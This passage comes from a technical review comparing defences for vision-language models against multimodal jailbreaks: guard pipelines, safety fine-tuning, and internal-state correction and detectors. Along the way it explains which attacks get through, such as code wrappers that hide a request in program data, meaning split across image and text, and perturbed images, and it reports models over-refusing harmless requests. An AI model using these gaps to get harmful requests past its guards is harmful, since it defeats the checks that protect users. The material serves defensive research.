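The final configuration still let through 43% of harmful requests, and it refused five in six harmless ones. Two repeat runs gave higher final ensemble attack success rates of 46% and 51%.

Re-screening was the step with reliable evidence. Zhang and colleagues tested all ten pairs of guard and target model, correcting for multiple comparisons. Re-screening significantly lowered ensemble ASR in eight pairs, while recovery with decoding did so in none. When they repeated the test on 100 new behaviours with the same settings, re-screening again lowered ensemble ASR in all ten pairs.

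This result depends heavily on one attack, the code wrapper. With that attack excluded, recovery and decoding produced a significant improvement in nine pairs, while re-screening did so in only two. An operator who expects attacks through images but not through code could therefore get most of the benefit from a transcript alone.

### Why decoding loses code and re-screening helps

Code is hard for this pipeline to screen because the harmful part can be in the program's data while its instructions look routine. In one case the decoding step accurately described what the functions did, but referred to the hidden request only as "a main task". The guard passed this harmless summary. The target model then received the original program, completed it and put the request back together.

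How much this matters depends on the guard. LlamaGuard-3, the one guard that the code wrapper didn't weaken, blocked 94% of these requests on Qwen2.5-VL before decoding and 21% after. Adding recovery and decoding made the system with LlamaGuard-3 less safe, raising the ensemble attack success rate from 66% to 78%. When re-screening gave LlamaGuard-3 the raw code again, the rate fell to 49%.

WildGuard started with a much lower block rate, stopping 28% of the code requests before decoding and 27% after. Zhang and colleagues withdrew their earlier claim that decoding removes a signal WildGuard uses. With re-screening, it blocked 45%, well above either figure alone, so it must have blocked largely different requests in raw and decoded form.

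Decoding also loses requests spread across an image, because a short restatement often doesn't combine the pieces. WildGuard blocked 29% of these requests after decoding and 84% when it also checked the transcript.

### Why no configuration was both safe and usable

The tests covered 30 configurations, combining five guards, two target models and three set-ups (the guard alone, the guard with recovery and decoding, and the guard with recovery, decoding and re-screening). None had both an ensemble ASR at or below 40% and over-refusal under 70%.

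Each step that reveals more of a request to the guard does so for harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Re-screening raised over-refusal in all ten pairs because it gives the guard two versions of each request, either of which can trigger a block. Guards that react strongly to risky wording, such as WildGuard and Qwen3Guard, catch more attacks but also refuse most of the harmless test set. LlamaGuard-3 does less of both. With re-screening on Qwen2.5-VL, it refused only 35.5% of harmless requests, but 49% of harmful ones still got through.

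Zhang and colleagues tried several ways out of this trade-off on Qwen2.5-VL:

- **Changing how readily a guard blocks.** They did this for each guard on its own, without the pipeline. With over-refusal limited to 60%, the lowest ensemble ASR any guard could reach was 56%.
- **Blocking only when both versions look harmful.** WildGuard's ensemble ASR rose to 76%, which is about what it achieves with no pipeline at all.
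- **Using a decoder about ten times larger.** With GuardReasoner-VL, the ASR fell from 25% to 5% on image attacks but rose from 14% to 25% on text encodings. Over-refusal went up slightly.
- **Rewording the instructions for recovery and decoding.** One version cut WildGuard's ensemble ASR from 45% to 28% on the nine attacks tested, but over-refusal rose from 63.5% to 78.5%.

This is strong evidence about one kind of pipeline, but it doesn't establish a general limit. Zhang and colleagues chose the 40% and 70% lines after seeing the results, to describe the gap they had found. If both lines were at 50%, LlamaGuard-3 with re-screening would qualify. InternVL3's own over-refusal rate, close to 60%, also left half of the 30 configurations only about ten points to spare. Everyday requests would draw fewer refusals than this test set.

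Operators may find it more useful to compare how much the full pipeline lowers each guard's ASR with how much it raises over-refusal. On Qwen2.5-VL, LlamaGuard-3's ensemble ASR fell by 17 points while its over-refusal rose by about seven. WildGuard's ASR fell by 34 points, but its over-refusal rose by 35. Recovery and decoding also took nearly twice as long as a guard alone and required about 2.2 times as many calls to the target model, and re-screening added another guard check.

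### Combining two kinds of defence

Supporters of text conversion can reply that nobody has to use the pipeline on its own. SemanticSmooth, the paraphrase-and-vote defence, fails on almost the opposite set of attacks from the pipeline. It cut the ASR of the code wrapper from 59% to 2% on Qwen2.5-VL, because a paraphrased program no longer works as a program. But it leaves images unchanged, so it did little against most image attacks.

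Zhang and colleagues screened each request with the pipeline first, then used SemanticSmooth on whatever passed. With WildGuard and re-screening, ensemble ASR fell from 43% to 30%, lower than in any of the 30 configurations. Over-refusal was almost unchanged at 84%, so the added safety had little effect on harmless users.

The result comes from one guard and one target model. Adding SemanticSmooth stopped 24 requests that had got through before but let 11 new ones succeed, a difference that would not be statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. It is still the most promising result in the study. It suggests that defenders should look for methods that fail on different attacks, since strengthening a single method mostly moved the pipeline along the same trade-off. Adding SemanticSmooth does not fix the 84% over-refusal rate, which would rule the system out for most services.

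### Inputs with no message to recover

All of this assumes that the input contains a message that a model can write down. Some attacks contain no such message. They use tiny pixel changes, data hidden invisibly in an image, or images whose encoded vectors carry a harmful meaning that no visible part of the picture shows. If the guard approves the harmless transcript of such an image, the target model still receives the original with the alteration intact.

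The case for converting images to text is less clear when a picture supplies part of a request's meaning. The recovery step allows only one sentence for everything in an image that isn't text, and that sentence could easily omit the detail that makes an innocent question harmful. All six image attacks in the study put the request into the picture as words, so the results provide little evidence of how often such omissions would occur.

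ECSO may be less exposed to both problems. Its self-check looks at the model's answer, so it can detect harm that nobody could have read in the input, and its final step discards the image. But the self-check normally receives the image too, so an altered image might affect the verdict as well as the answer. The main safety tests that Gou and colleagues used, MM-SafetyBench and VLSafe, contain no images altered in this way.

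## The case for training models and guards on images and video

A text version of an image or video leaves out some of the original, and the missing part may be what made the request harmful. Supporters of training on images and video therefore want the model and its guard to learn to judge the original input. They also doubt that safety learned from text carries over to images.

Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, compared safety training on text alone with training on images and text together, using the open vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-7B. After text-only training, the model refused every plain request in AdvBench, a public set of harmful written instructions. But it still answered 87.0% of FigStep requests, which put the harmful text in an image, down from 90.4% before training. Training on images and text together cut that figure to zero.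 They counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. This measure is crude, but it is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

Training LLaVA-1.5-7B to use images also made it less safe on text. Without an image, it failed to refuse 26.5% of a set of unsafe questions, compared with 9.5% for the language model it was built from. Removing the harmful examples that Llama Guard found in LLaVA's training data only lowered the rate to 22.5%.

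### Supervised fine-tuning: VLGuard

Zong and colleagues' dataset, VLGuard, has 2,000 training images, including memes, advertisements and privacy-sensitive photographs. GPT-4 wrote the questions and answers. Each of the 977 harmful images has one question, with an answer that explains the harm. Each safe image has a harmless question and a harmful one, so the model can't learn to refuse based on the image alone.

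Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to reproduce these answers. If v is the image, x the question and y the reference answer, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}=-\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid v,x,y_{<t})$$

where θ stands for the model's weights and t counts the tokens of the answer. The loss is low when the model gives each token of the reference answer a high probability.

Training LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard and 5,000 ordinary examples took less than an hour on two GPUs. Afterward, the model failed to refuse 0.2% of harmful images, down from 72.6%, and 0.9% of harmful questions about safe images, down from 87.5%.

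These results were promising for 2024, but the models were weak by current standards and most of the attacks were simple. Later work changed the data and the objective. Li and colleagues describe a successor, Robust-VLGuard, that includes mismatched image-text pairs and also aims to protect models against random image noise. Other researchers moved to preference training and adversarial training.

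### Preference training: SPA-VL

Preference training shows the model a better and a worse answer to the same question, while supervised fine-tuning shows it only good answers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) built *SPA-VL*, a dataset of 100,788 such comparisons. They collected answers from 12 models and had GPT-4V choose between two at a time for harmlessness and helpfulness, asking it twice with the order of the answers reversed. The preferred answers are not always safe. An automatic classifier rated 11.7% of those in the training set unsafe, compared with 42.2% of the rejected ones.

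One of their two training methods, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid v,x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid v,x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid v,x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid v,x)}\right]\right)$$

Here y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ the rejected one and p_ref the model before this training. β scales the difference, and the function σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The loss is lower the more training has raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one. The other method, PPO, first trains a separate model to score answers and then uses its scores as rewards.

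On LLaVA-1.5-7B, DPO lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) on MM-SafetyBench from 20.5% to 0.6%, and PPO lowered it to 0.45%. Most of the improvement required thousands of comparisons. With DPO, the ASR was still 18.8% after 1,000 comparisons and fell to 4.5% after 5,000.

A model seems to learn more about what to avoid when some of the rejected answers are clearly harmful. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues used only answers from the three safest models, a simple text attack succeeded 65.4% of the time. With about the same amount of data from all 12 models, it succeeded 6.5% of the time.

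### Adversarial training

Neither dataset is designed to protect a model against tiny pixel changes, which leave no message for a transcript to recover. Adversarial training addresses these by attacking the model while it learns:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in S}\;\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\right]$$

Here, x is the whole input, y is the correct output and S is the set of allowed changes. The inner step searches for the change δ on which the model f performs worst, and the outer step adjusts the model's weights so that it performs better on the changed input.

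Lu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Multimodal Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, apply adversarial training to the projector, the small network that passes image vectors to the language model. They train it to give an altered image nearly the same vectors as the original. Their full method, ProEAT, then trains the projector and language model together on altered images and altered text. It uses one loss to teach the model to refuse the altered harmful requests and another to keep its answers to ordinary requests normal. During training, ProEAT gives more weight to whichever loss has recently been larger.

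They compared ProEAT with VLGuard on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The table gives the ASR for three of the five attacks and the mean over all five.

| Training | Text templates | FigStep | Related harmful images | Mean of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 69% | 36% | 32% | 45.2% |
| VLGuard | 50% | 0% | 0% | 11.2% |
| ProEAT | 8% | 18% | 0% | 5.4% |

ProEAT did better on average, but VLGuard did better on FigStep. Training the projector alone reduced the FigStep rate to 4%. Training the language model as well and adding text attacks raised that rate, but reduced the rate for related harmful images from 16% to zero. None of the five attacks uses the tiny pixel changes that ProEAT trains against, so the comparison mainly shows that its training also helps against other kinds of attack.

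Li and colleagues report that later work combined adversarial training with preference training. One method, adversary-aware DPO, alters the image and the model's internal representation while the model learns which answers to prefer.

### Models that watch video

Video can weaken a model's refusals even when the typed question is openly harmful. In *From Evaluation to Defense*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on 3,800 harmful questions, with and without the harmful videos the questions were about. They count a request as defended if the model refuses or gives a harmless answer, so the defended rate is 100% minus the ASR. Adding the video lowered the defended rate from 98.4% to 73.0% for GPT-4o, from 99.5% to 86.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 89.3% to 18.4% for the small open model VideoLLaMA3-2B. Part of the drop may be because some questions are hard to answer harmfully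 without the video they refer to.

The content of the extra frames seems to matter more than their number. When Sun and colleagues turned still images into motionless videos, using more frames barely changed the results. With real videos, using nine frames from across the clip instead of the middle frame lowered the defended rate of Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 73.5% to 62.6%.

Their defence, VideoSafety-R1, which Sun and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, uses 46,000 training examples in three stages:

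1. **Learning to notice harm (6,000 examples).** They add one trainable vector, called an alarm token, to the video's vectors and another to the question's. The model learns to answer while small classifiers use the two tokens to label the video and the question as harmful or safe.
2. **Learning to explain (15,000 examples).** The model learns to write out its reasoning, a final answer and a separate safety label for the video and the question.
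3. **Reinforcement learning (25,000 examples).** The model writes several responses to the same input. Training makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

The reward in the last stage is

$$r=r_{\text{format}}+\alpha\,r_{\text{ROUGE}}+\gamma_1 r_v+\gamma_2 r_t$$

The first term rewards the right layout, and the last two reward correct labels for the video and the question. ROUGE measures how many words the answer shares with a safe reference answer. Its weight, α, changes with the labels:

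$$\alpha=\alpha_{\min}+(1-C_vC_t)(\alpha_{\max}-\alpha_{\min})$$

C_v and C_t are each 1 if the corresponding label is correct and 0 if not. When both are correct, α takes its lowest value, which gives the model more freedom in wording its answer. If either is wrong, α rises to its highest value and pushes the model towards the reference.

On VideoLLaMA3-2B, the defended rate rose from 18.4% to 89.5%, a gain of 71.1 percentage points made possible by the very low starting point. Qwen2.5-VL-7B started at 57.3% and gained 38.1 points. Fine-tuning on the video data alone, without alarm tokens or reinforcement learning, brought VideoLLaMA3-2B to 74.0%, so most of its gain on this test came from having relevant examples. The test and training examples come from the same pool of videos and questions, which probably makes the test easier than one using unfamiliar material.

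Sun and colleagues also compared ways of training Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Training | Harmful video requests defended | FigStep requests defended | Harmless video questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 57.3% | 23.8% | 2.8% |
| VLGuard | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| SPA-VL | 86.9% | 98.8% | 0.0% |
| VideoSafety-R1 | 95.4% | 87.0% | 1.0% |

VLGuard's perfect safety scores aren't useful here because the model refused almost everything. Of the other two, SPA-VL, which trains on images, did better on the image attack, and VideoSafety-R1 did better on video. SPA-VL's answers to the harmful video requests were also less helpful, scoring 2.3 out of 5 compared with 3.4 for VideoSafety-R1.

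This is good evidence that video examples help, but weaker evidence that a defender needs them. The untrained models usually refused the same questions without a video, so the typed words often revealed the harm. A text guard might have caught many of these requests without any video training, but the comparison didn't include one.

Text can also help produce the training data. *SafeVid* (2025) uses detailed written descriptions of videos to let a language model apply safety rules, and builds 350,000 preference pairs this way. It then trains the video model on those pairs with DPO. This combines the two approaches, but any harm the descriptions leave out could also be missing from the training data.

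### Guards that receive the picture

An operator who can't retrain a model can put an image-trained guard in front of it. GuardReasoner-VL receives the image and text together and reasons about them before giving a verdict. Li and colleagues report that its developers used reinforcement learning to train it to find hidden harmful content. In the tests described earlier, it caught nearly every request written plainly in an image. Adding a transcript still helped it block more image attacks overall, so it had not acted on all the text in the images.

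Meta's Llama Guard 4 checks images and text against a fixed list of hazards. Yeon, Ha and colleagues tested it in front of LLaVA-1.5-7B in *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (2026). With the guard in place, three text attacks using requests from MM-SafetyBench succeeded between 5.8% and 8.5% of the time, and FigStep succeeded 4.1% of the time. The guard did worse when an attack split the meaning between the image and the text. One such attack, in which neither part contains the whole request, succeeded 20.2% of the time.

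The failures were more widespread on VLSU, a test set whose unsafe requests combine images and text that may each look harmless. Three attacks that used both image and text succeeded 17.5% to 28.4% of the time, and even FigStep succeeded 22.7% of the time. When Yeon and colleagues sent the VLSU requests without an added attack, only 5.5% got through. Splitting the meaning between image and text usually didn't defeat the guard by itself, but the guard failed more often when an attacker also disguised the request.

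Yeon and colleagues tested Llama Guard 4 as a competitor to their own detector, so the comparison warrants some caution. Still, Llama Guard 4 was much better than no guard. Without a guard, the three combined attacks on VLSU succeeded at least 84% of the time.

### SelfGuard: learning what normal inputs look like

Llama Guard 4 has to recognise harm, and attackers keep finding new ways to present it. Jing, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGuard*, instead train a detector on harmless image-text pairs and teach it to notice departures from them. They create the departures by altering the harmless pairs in three ways, and each gives the detector a separate task:

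- **Mismatch.** They swap the question, change what it refers to or cover part of the image. A classifier learns to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones.
- **Harmful concepts.** They add a harmful concept to the text and image. The detector compares each input with a stored list of such concepts. Harmless inputs should match the list weakly and evenly, and a small network learns to reconstruct that pattern. A poor reconstruction is a warning sign.
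- **Suspicious formatting.** They add wording or text in the image that resembles a disguised request. The detector learns to separate this from ordinary rewording and cropping.

CLIP encoders supply the image and text vectors for all three tasks. The final score is

$$E=\alpha S_{\text{mismatch}}+\beta S_{\text{format}}+\gamma S_{\text{concept}}$$

where each S measures one kind of departure and the detector learns the weights during training. It flags any input whose score exceeds a threshold chosen on separate data.

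Jing and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random harmful input scores higher than a random harmless one. SelfGuard scored 0.977 on MM-SafetyBench and 0.982 on FigStep. JailDAM, an earlier detector that also avoids harmful training examples, scored 0.947 and 0.961. With only one of its three tasks, SelfGuard scored at most 0.914 on MM-SafetyBench, so the tasks seem to catch different things.

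These scores may overstate how well the detector works. The harmless test inputs came from MM-Vet, a general test of usefulness, and probably differ from the harmful ones in style as well as safety. When Jing and colleagues made the harmless questions longer, more complex or more like templates, SelfGuard wrongly flagged 20.2% of them, compared with 34.9% for JailDAM and 39.9% for a 7B model trained on VLGuard. SelfGuard was the best of the detectors tested, but wrongly flagging one in five of these questions would still be a serious problem for a service whose users often write them.

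SelfGuard still depends on known attacks even though it is trained on harmless pairs, because its designers supplied the list of harmful concepts and chose alterations that resemble existing jailbreaks. An attack with a natural-looking image, a relevant question and no listed concept could be much harder to detect. Jing and colleagues leave tests against fully adaptive attackers to future work.

### Does the training transfer to new attacks?

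Critics object that a trained defence protects only against the carriers in its training data. Two results support them: text-only training failed on FigStep, and VLGuard still had a 50% ASR on text templates. But when Zong and colleagues left all privacy examples out of a smaller training set, the model still refused every harmful privacy image in the test. Refusals therefore seem to extend more easily to a new kind of harm than to a new carrier.

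Some training does extend to new carriers. VLGuard stopped FigStep without training on that attack, although its memes and advertisements had already exposed the model to words in pictures. VideoSafety-R1 gives a clearer test, because Sun and colleagues measured how each part of its video training affected VideoLLaMA3-2B on the still images of MM-SafetyBench:

| Training on video | Harmful video requests defended | MM-SafetyBench requests defended |
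|---|---|---|
| None | 18.4% | 30.1% |
| Alarm-token stage only | 83.1% | 40.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, without alarm tokens | 83.6% | 58.3% |
| Full method | 89.5% | 89.2% |

Alarm-token training and reinforcement learning did about equally well on video, but reinforcement learning transferred better to images, and combining the two transferred best. This suggests that the critics are right about simple fine-tuning but only partly right about training in general. The result comes from one small model, and the test doesn't include requests in code or pictures of code, where the decode gap might remain.

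### Does it make models refuse too much?

Over-refusal is a risk, but its severity depends heavily on the training data. When Zong and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard alone, the share of harmless but alarming-sounding questions it answered fell from 91.2% to 41.6%. Adding 5,000 ordinary examples raised it to 80.8%. Text-only examples worked about as well as ones with images, so the fix doesn't require more image data.

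The base model also affects how often a safety-trained model refuses harmless questions. VideoSafety-R1 raised refusals of harmless video questions from 0.7% to 13.4% on VideoLLaMA3-2B, but lowered them from 2.8% to 1.0% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to Qwen's earlier reinforcement learning. But Qwen refused almost everything after VLGuard training, which shows that a strong base model does not prevent over-refusal by itself.

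Guards can also block harmless requests. In Yeon and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard 4 lowered accuracy on MOSSBench, a set of harmless requests that often trigger refusals, from 82.1% to 74.8%. It lowered accuracy on ordinary questions about images by only half a point. An operator would need to test a guard on harmless requests close to the subjects it blocks, since a general accuracy test would barely show the drop.

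## The case for correcting the model's internal state

Safety training changes the weights a model uses for every request, including harmless ones and harmful ones it would have refused anyway. Supporters of internal correction would leave the weights alone and intervene only while the model runs. They argue that the language model can still refuse, but that adding an image moves its internal representation away from the region that triggers a refusal, so a defender can measure that movement and undo it.

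In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on the harmful written requests in VLSafe, with and without images. Its answers were unsafe 1.9% of the time with no image, 56.9% with a blank image, and 61.5% with the dataset's harmless photographs. A blank image has no content that could make a request more persuasive, so most of the effect on this model must come from the presence of image vectors in the input.

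ECSO, the captioning defence, avoids the problem by discarding the picture before the model gives its final answer, whereas internal correction keeps it and removes only part of its effect on the model's representation.

### Three ways to undo the image's effect

CMRM, ShiftDC and JRS-Rem all change the vector at the last position of the input, which the model uses to predict the first word of its answer. They differ in how they measure the image's effect and how much of it they remove.

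| Method | Comparison | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CMRM | the question with a blank picture, and with none | the whole difference |
| ShiftDC | the question with the picture, and with a caption instead | the part that makes the input look safer |
| JRS-Rem | the question with the picture, and with none | the part that leads from refusal to compliance, if it is large enough |

CMRM, which Liu, Shang and colleagues developed, is the simplest. If h is the model's representation of the question and picture, the corrected version is

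$$h^{*}=h+\alpha\,(h_{\text{text}}-h_{\text{blank}})$$

where the last two vectors represent the question alone and the question with a blank picture, and α sets the strength. With α at 1, CMRM cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe answers on VLSafe from 61.5% to 3.2%, and accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, fell from 68.0% to 66.1%. With α at 2, it pushed the representation so far that the answers broke down.

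Subtracting the whole difference risks removing information the model needs to interpret the picture. Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, designed ShiftDC to remove less. They average the model's representations of harmless text inputs, subtract the average for harmful ones, and call the result the safety direction, s. For each new input, the model captions the picture and processes the question with that caption. If m is the difference between the picture version and the caption version, ShiftDC subtracts only the part of m that lies along s:

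$$h^{*}=h-\frac{m\cdot s}{\|s\|^{2}}\,s$$

In the ShiftDC paper's own tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShiftDC lowered the attack success rate (ASR) on FigStep from 62.4% to 8.5%, slightly better than ECSO's 9.7%. ShiftDC barely changed the model's usefulness score on MM-Vet, from 30.5 to 30.4, while ECSO lowered it to 25.4.

### How JRS-Rem works

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, argue that ShiftDC uses the wrong direction, because the direction that separates harmful from harmless inputs describes what a request is about, while a defender wants to change whether the model refuses. The two methods also explain jailbreaks differently. ShiftDC is based on the idea that the image prevents the model from recognising the harm, whereas their own method, JRS-Rem, is based on the idea that the model recognises the harm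 but fails to refuse.

Wei and colleagues therefore compare harmful requests only with other harmful requests. They take 50 that the model refused and 50 that it answered, all from HADES, and keep an example only if three separate judging methods agree on its label. At each layer, the jailbreak direction is the unit vector from the average refused representation to the average jailbroken one:

$$d=\frac{\mu_{\text{jail}}-\mu_{\text{ref}}}{\|\mu_{\text{jail}}-\mu_{\text{ref}}\|}$$

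They calculate this once for each model. When a new request arrives, JRS-Rem does the following at every layer:

1. It compares the model's representation of the full input with its representation of the text alone. The difference, Δh, is the shift that the image caused.
2. It projects that shift onto the jailbreak direction, which gives a single number, s = Δh · d.
3. It divides s by the length of Δh. The result is the share of the movement that points towards a jailbreak, from −1 to 1.
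4. If this share is above 0.2, it subtracts s times d from the representation. Otherwise, it changes nothing.

The correction happens once, just before the model produces the first word of its answer.

An example in two dimensions shows what the subtraction does. Suppose the jailbreak direction is (1, 0), the model's state with the image is (2.0, 1.0), and the image caused a shift of (0.6, 0.8). Without the image, the state would have been (1.4, 0.2). The projection is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6. The shift has length 1, so its share is also 0.6, well above the threshold. The corrected state is

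$$(2.0,\,1.0)-0.6\times(1,\,0)=(1.4,\,1.0)$$

The first coordinate returns to its text-only value of 1.4, and the second keeps everything the image added. If the shift had been (0.1, 1.0), its share would have been about 0.1, and JRS-Rem would have left the state unchanged.

A threshold of 0.2 is higher than it may look, because real representations have thousands of dimensions, and unrelated directions in such a space are almost always close to perpendicular, with a share near zero. Wei and colleagues found that the share tended to be above 0.3 for successful jailbreaks and below 0.1 for harmless inputs.

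### Results on LLaVA-1.5-7B

The main test used HADES requests whose text is openly harmful, each paired with an image that combines a related generated picture and the harmful keyword. Wei and colleagues compared JRS-Rem with four other defences, including AdaShield, which adds a written safety instruction to the prompt.

| Defence | ASR on HADES | Usefulness (MM-Vet) | Usefulness (MME) |
|---|---|---|---|
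| None | 84.9% | 32.1 | 1,755 |
| AdaShield | 29.0% | 27.3 | 1,292 |
| ECSO | 31.6% | 30.1 | 1,506 |
| ShiftDC | 72.9% | 30.0 | 1,573 |
| CMRM | 74.5% | 15.3 | 680 |
| JRS-Rem | 12.4% | 31.6 | 1,755 |

JRS-Rem was the safest defense and reduced usefulness the least. The direction itself seems to matter, since removing an equally large component along a random direction left the ASR at 84.2%. The direction also doesn't seem specific to HADES. When Wei and colleagues estimated it from each of two other datasets, the ASR on HADES was 13.2% and 13.6%.

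The comparison probably overstates how much usefulness ECSO loses. Wei and colleagues left out ECSO's self-check, which normally lets the model keep the picture for nearly all ordinary questions, so the model answered every question from a caption.

ShiftDC and CMRM did much worse than in their developers' own tests. ShiftDC's harmful examples came from MM-SafetyBench, and on that dataset it cut the ASR from 81.4% to 45.7%, a much larger drop than on HADES. Its direction may transfer less well to HADES. CMRM measures the effect of a blank picture, so its measurement can't include the effect of harmful content in a HADES image. That doesn't explain why CMRM's usefulness scores fell so sharply, so the two teams' implementations may also have differed.

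Wei and colleagues stopped every answer at 128 tokens, a quarter of HarmBench's standard length. This could favour all the defences in the test, because an answer that began safely and turned harmful later could have counted as a success for the defence.

### Where JRS-Rem helps less

JRS-Rem was less effective on LLaVA-1.5-7B when the typed text was harmless and the harm was visible only in the image. The ASR fell from 67.0% to 35.3%, no better than AdaShield's 35.2%, possibly because the correction moves the representation back towards its text-only position, and harmless text contains nothing for the model to refuse. But on InternVL-Chat-19B the ASR for the same requests fell from 67.7% to 3.6%, so this weakness can't apply to every model.

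The method's advantage over text conversion is clearer when an image contains changes with no readable message. On HADES images that included a part optimised against LLaVA-1.5-7B, JRS-Rem cut the attack success rate from 76.1% to 11.3%. Those images also contained ordinary harmful text and pictures, so the result doesn't show how much of the drop came from countering the optimised part.

Correction has much less room to help newer models, because fewer of these attacks succeed on them. With combined HADES images and no defence, the ASR was 11.1% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 2.4% on Qwen3-VL-8B. JRS-Rem lowered these rates to 2.0% and 0.9%. As noted earlier, an unrelated harmless picture did not weaken GPT-4o's refusals, which also suggests that the blank-picture effect is partly a weakness of older open models. These newer models can still fail against other attacks, but the large gains on LLaVA-1.5-7B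 are a poor guide to what an operator would gain today.

### What correction does to harmless requests

The threshold protects harmless requests. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, lowering it from 0.2 to zero reduced the ASR on HADES by only one more point, to 11.4%, but cut accuracy on ScienceQA from 64.0% to 59.3%. With the threshold raised to 0.5, accuracy stayed at 64.0% but the ASR rose to 51.8%.

Methods that push every input towards refusal lack this protection for harmless inputs. *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows that such steering also shifts the representations of harmless inputs, which explains why the model starts refusing them. The paper's method, NullSteer, identifies the directions that harmless inputs occupy in the representation space and restricts corrections to the remaining directions, so the correction to a harmless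 input should be close to zero. JRS-Rem instead protects harmless inputs by using a threshold to decide when to apply a correction.

Wei and colleagues used only ordinary questions to measure how much JRS-Rem reduces a model's usefulness, so their scores could miss refusals of harmless questions that sound alarming, such as a nurse's question about a drug overdose.

### Detectors that read the internal state

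An operator can also use internal signals to decide whether to block a request, without changing the representation. *HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) looks for internal signs of a tendency to refuse, even if the model goes on to comply.

They start with a list of words typical of refusals and warnings, such as "sorry" and "illegal". A language model can convert the vector at any layer into scores for every word in its vocabulary, as it normally does at the last layer to choose the next word. HiddenDetect does this at each layer and measures how closely the scores match the list, using the cosine of the angle between the two:

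$$F_\ell=\frac{h_\ell\cdot r}{\|h_\ell\|\,\|r\|}$$

Here h contains the word scores at layer ℓ, and r has a 1 for each word on the list and a 0 for every other word. HiddenDetect uses six harmful and six harmless examples to find the layers that best separate the two groups. It then adds up the match between h and r over those layers and flags the request if the total exceeds a threshold.

On LLaVA-1.6-7B, its detection AUROC was 0.997 on MM-SafetyBench and 0.846 on FigStep images. In a separate test with a simpler score, using only the selected layers instead of all of them raised the FigStep AUROC from 0.640 to 0.830.

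HiddenDetect's near-perfect score on MM-SafetyBench should be treated with the same caution as SelfGuard's, since the harmless inputs again came from MM-Vet. XSTest is a harder test, a text-only set that includes harmless questions written to sound dangerous. HiddenDetect scored 0.868 on it with LLaVA and 0.762 with the older Qwen-VL. It still outperformed the other detectors in the comparison, but an operator would have to accept many false alarms or missed attacks.

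### FlowGuard: checking how image and text combine

FlowGuard, which Yeon and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, looks for unusual interactions between the image and the text. It runs the model three times, once with the question alone, once with the image and a neutral instruction, and once with the original question and image. Each run gives a probability for every possible first word of the answer. FlowGuard summarises the three sets of probabilities in four numbers:

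$$U_v=D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{both}}\,\|\,P_{\text{text}}),\qquad U_t=D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{both}}\,\|\,P_{\text{image}})$$

$$R=1-\text{JSD}(P_{\text{text}}\,\|\,P_{\text{image}}),\qquad S=\frac{H(P_{\text{text}})+H(P_{\text{image}})}{2}-H(P_{\text{both}})$$

D_KL measures how badly one set of probabilities predicts another, so the two U values measure how far the combined prediction departs from the prediction based on the text or the image alone. JSD is a symmetrical measure of difference, so R is high when the text and image lead to similar predictions. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty.

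S is positive when combining the image and text makes the model more certain. If the model chooses evenly among four words in each of the separate runs, its uncertainty in each is 2 bits. S is then 1 if the combined run narrows the choice to two words (1 bit), and −1 if it spreads the choice evenly over eight (3 bits). Leaving out S reduced attack detection more than leaving out any other number.

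Yeon and colleagues calculated these numbers for 10,000 harmless image questions and used them to train an isolation forest, an algorithm that needs no examples of attacks. It repeatedly splits the data at random and flags points that take unusually few splits to separate from the rest.

The table sets FlowGuard's results on LLaVA-1.5-7B beside the earlier ones for Llama Guard 4. Each range covers three attacks.

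| Attack | ASR, no defence | ASR, Llama Guard 4 | ASR, FlowGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only, on MM-SafetyBench | 52.0–58.4% | 5.8–8.5% | 9.1–14.2% |
| FigStep, on MM-SafetyBench | 84.0% | 4.1% | 7.2% |
| Image and text together, on VLSU | 84.2–93.8% | 17.5–28.4% | 8.4–8.9% |

FlowGuard did better where the harm depended on combining the image and text, while Llama Guard 4 did better where the harm was recognisable in the image or the text alone. Their different weaknesses make them good candidates for use together, though Yeon and colleagues did not report testing that combination.

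The results on harmless inputs are fairly reassuring, given that a detector trained only on ordinary image questions might flag anything unfamiliar. With FlowGuard, accuracy on MOSSBench fell from 82.1% to 79.5%, a smaller drop than with Llama Guard 4. FlowGuard also took about 1.3 seconds per request, compared with 2.3 for Llama Guard 4.

### SafeRI: correcting an answer in progress

JRS-Rem and FlowGuard act at the start of the answer, but some answers become harmful only later. *SafeRI* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2026) checks the model's state before every token and intervenes when the answer is about to become unsafe.

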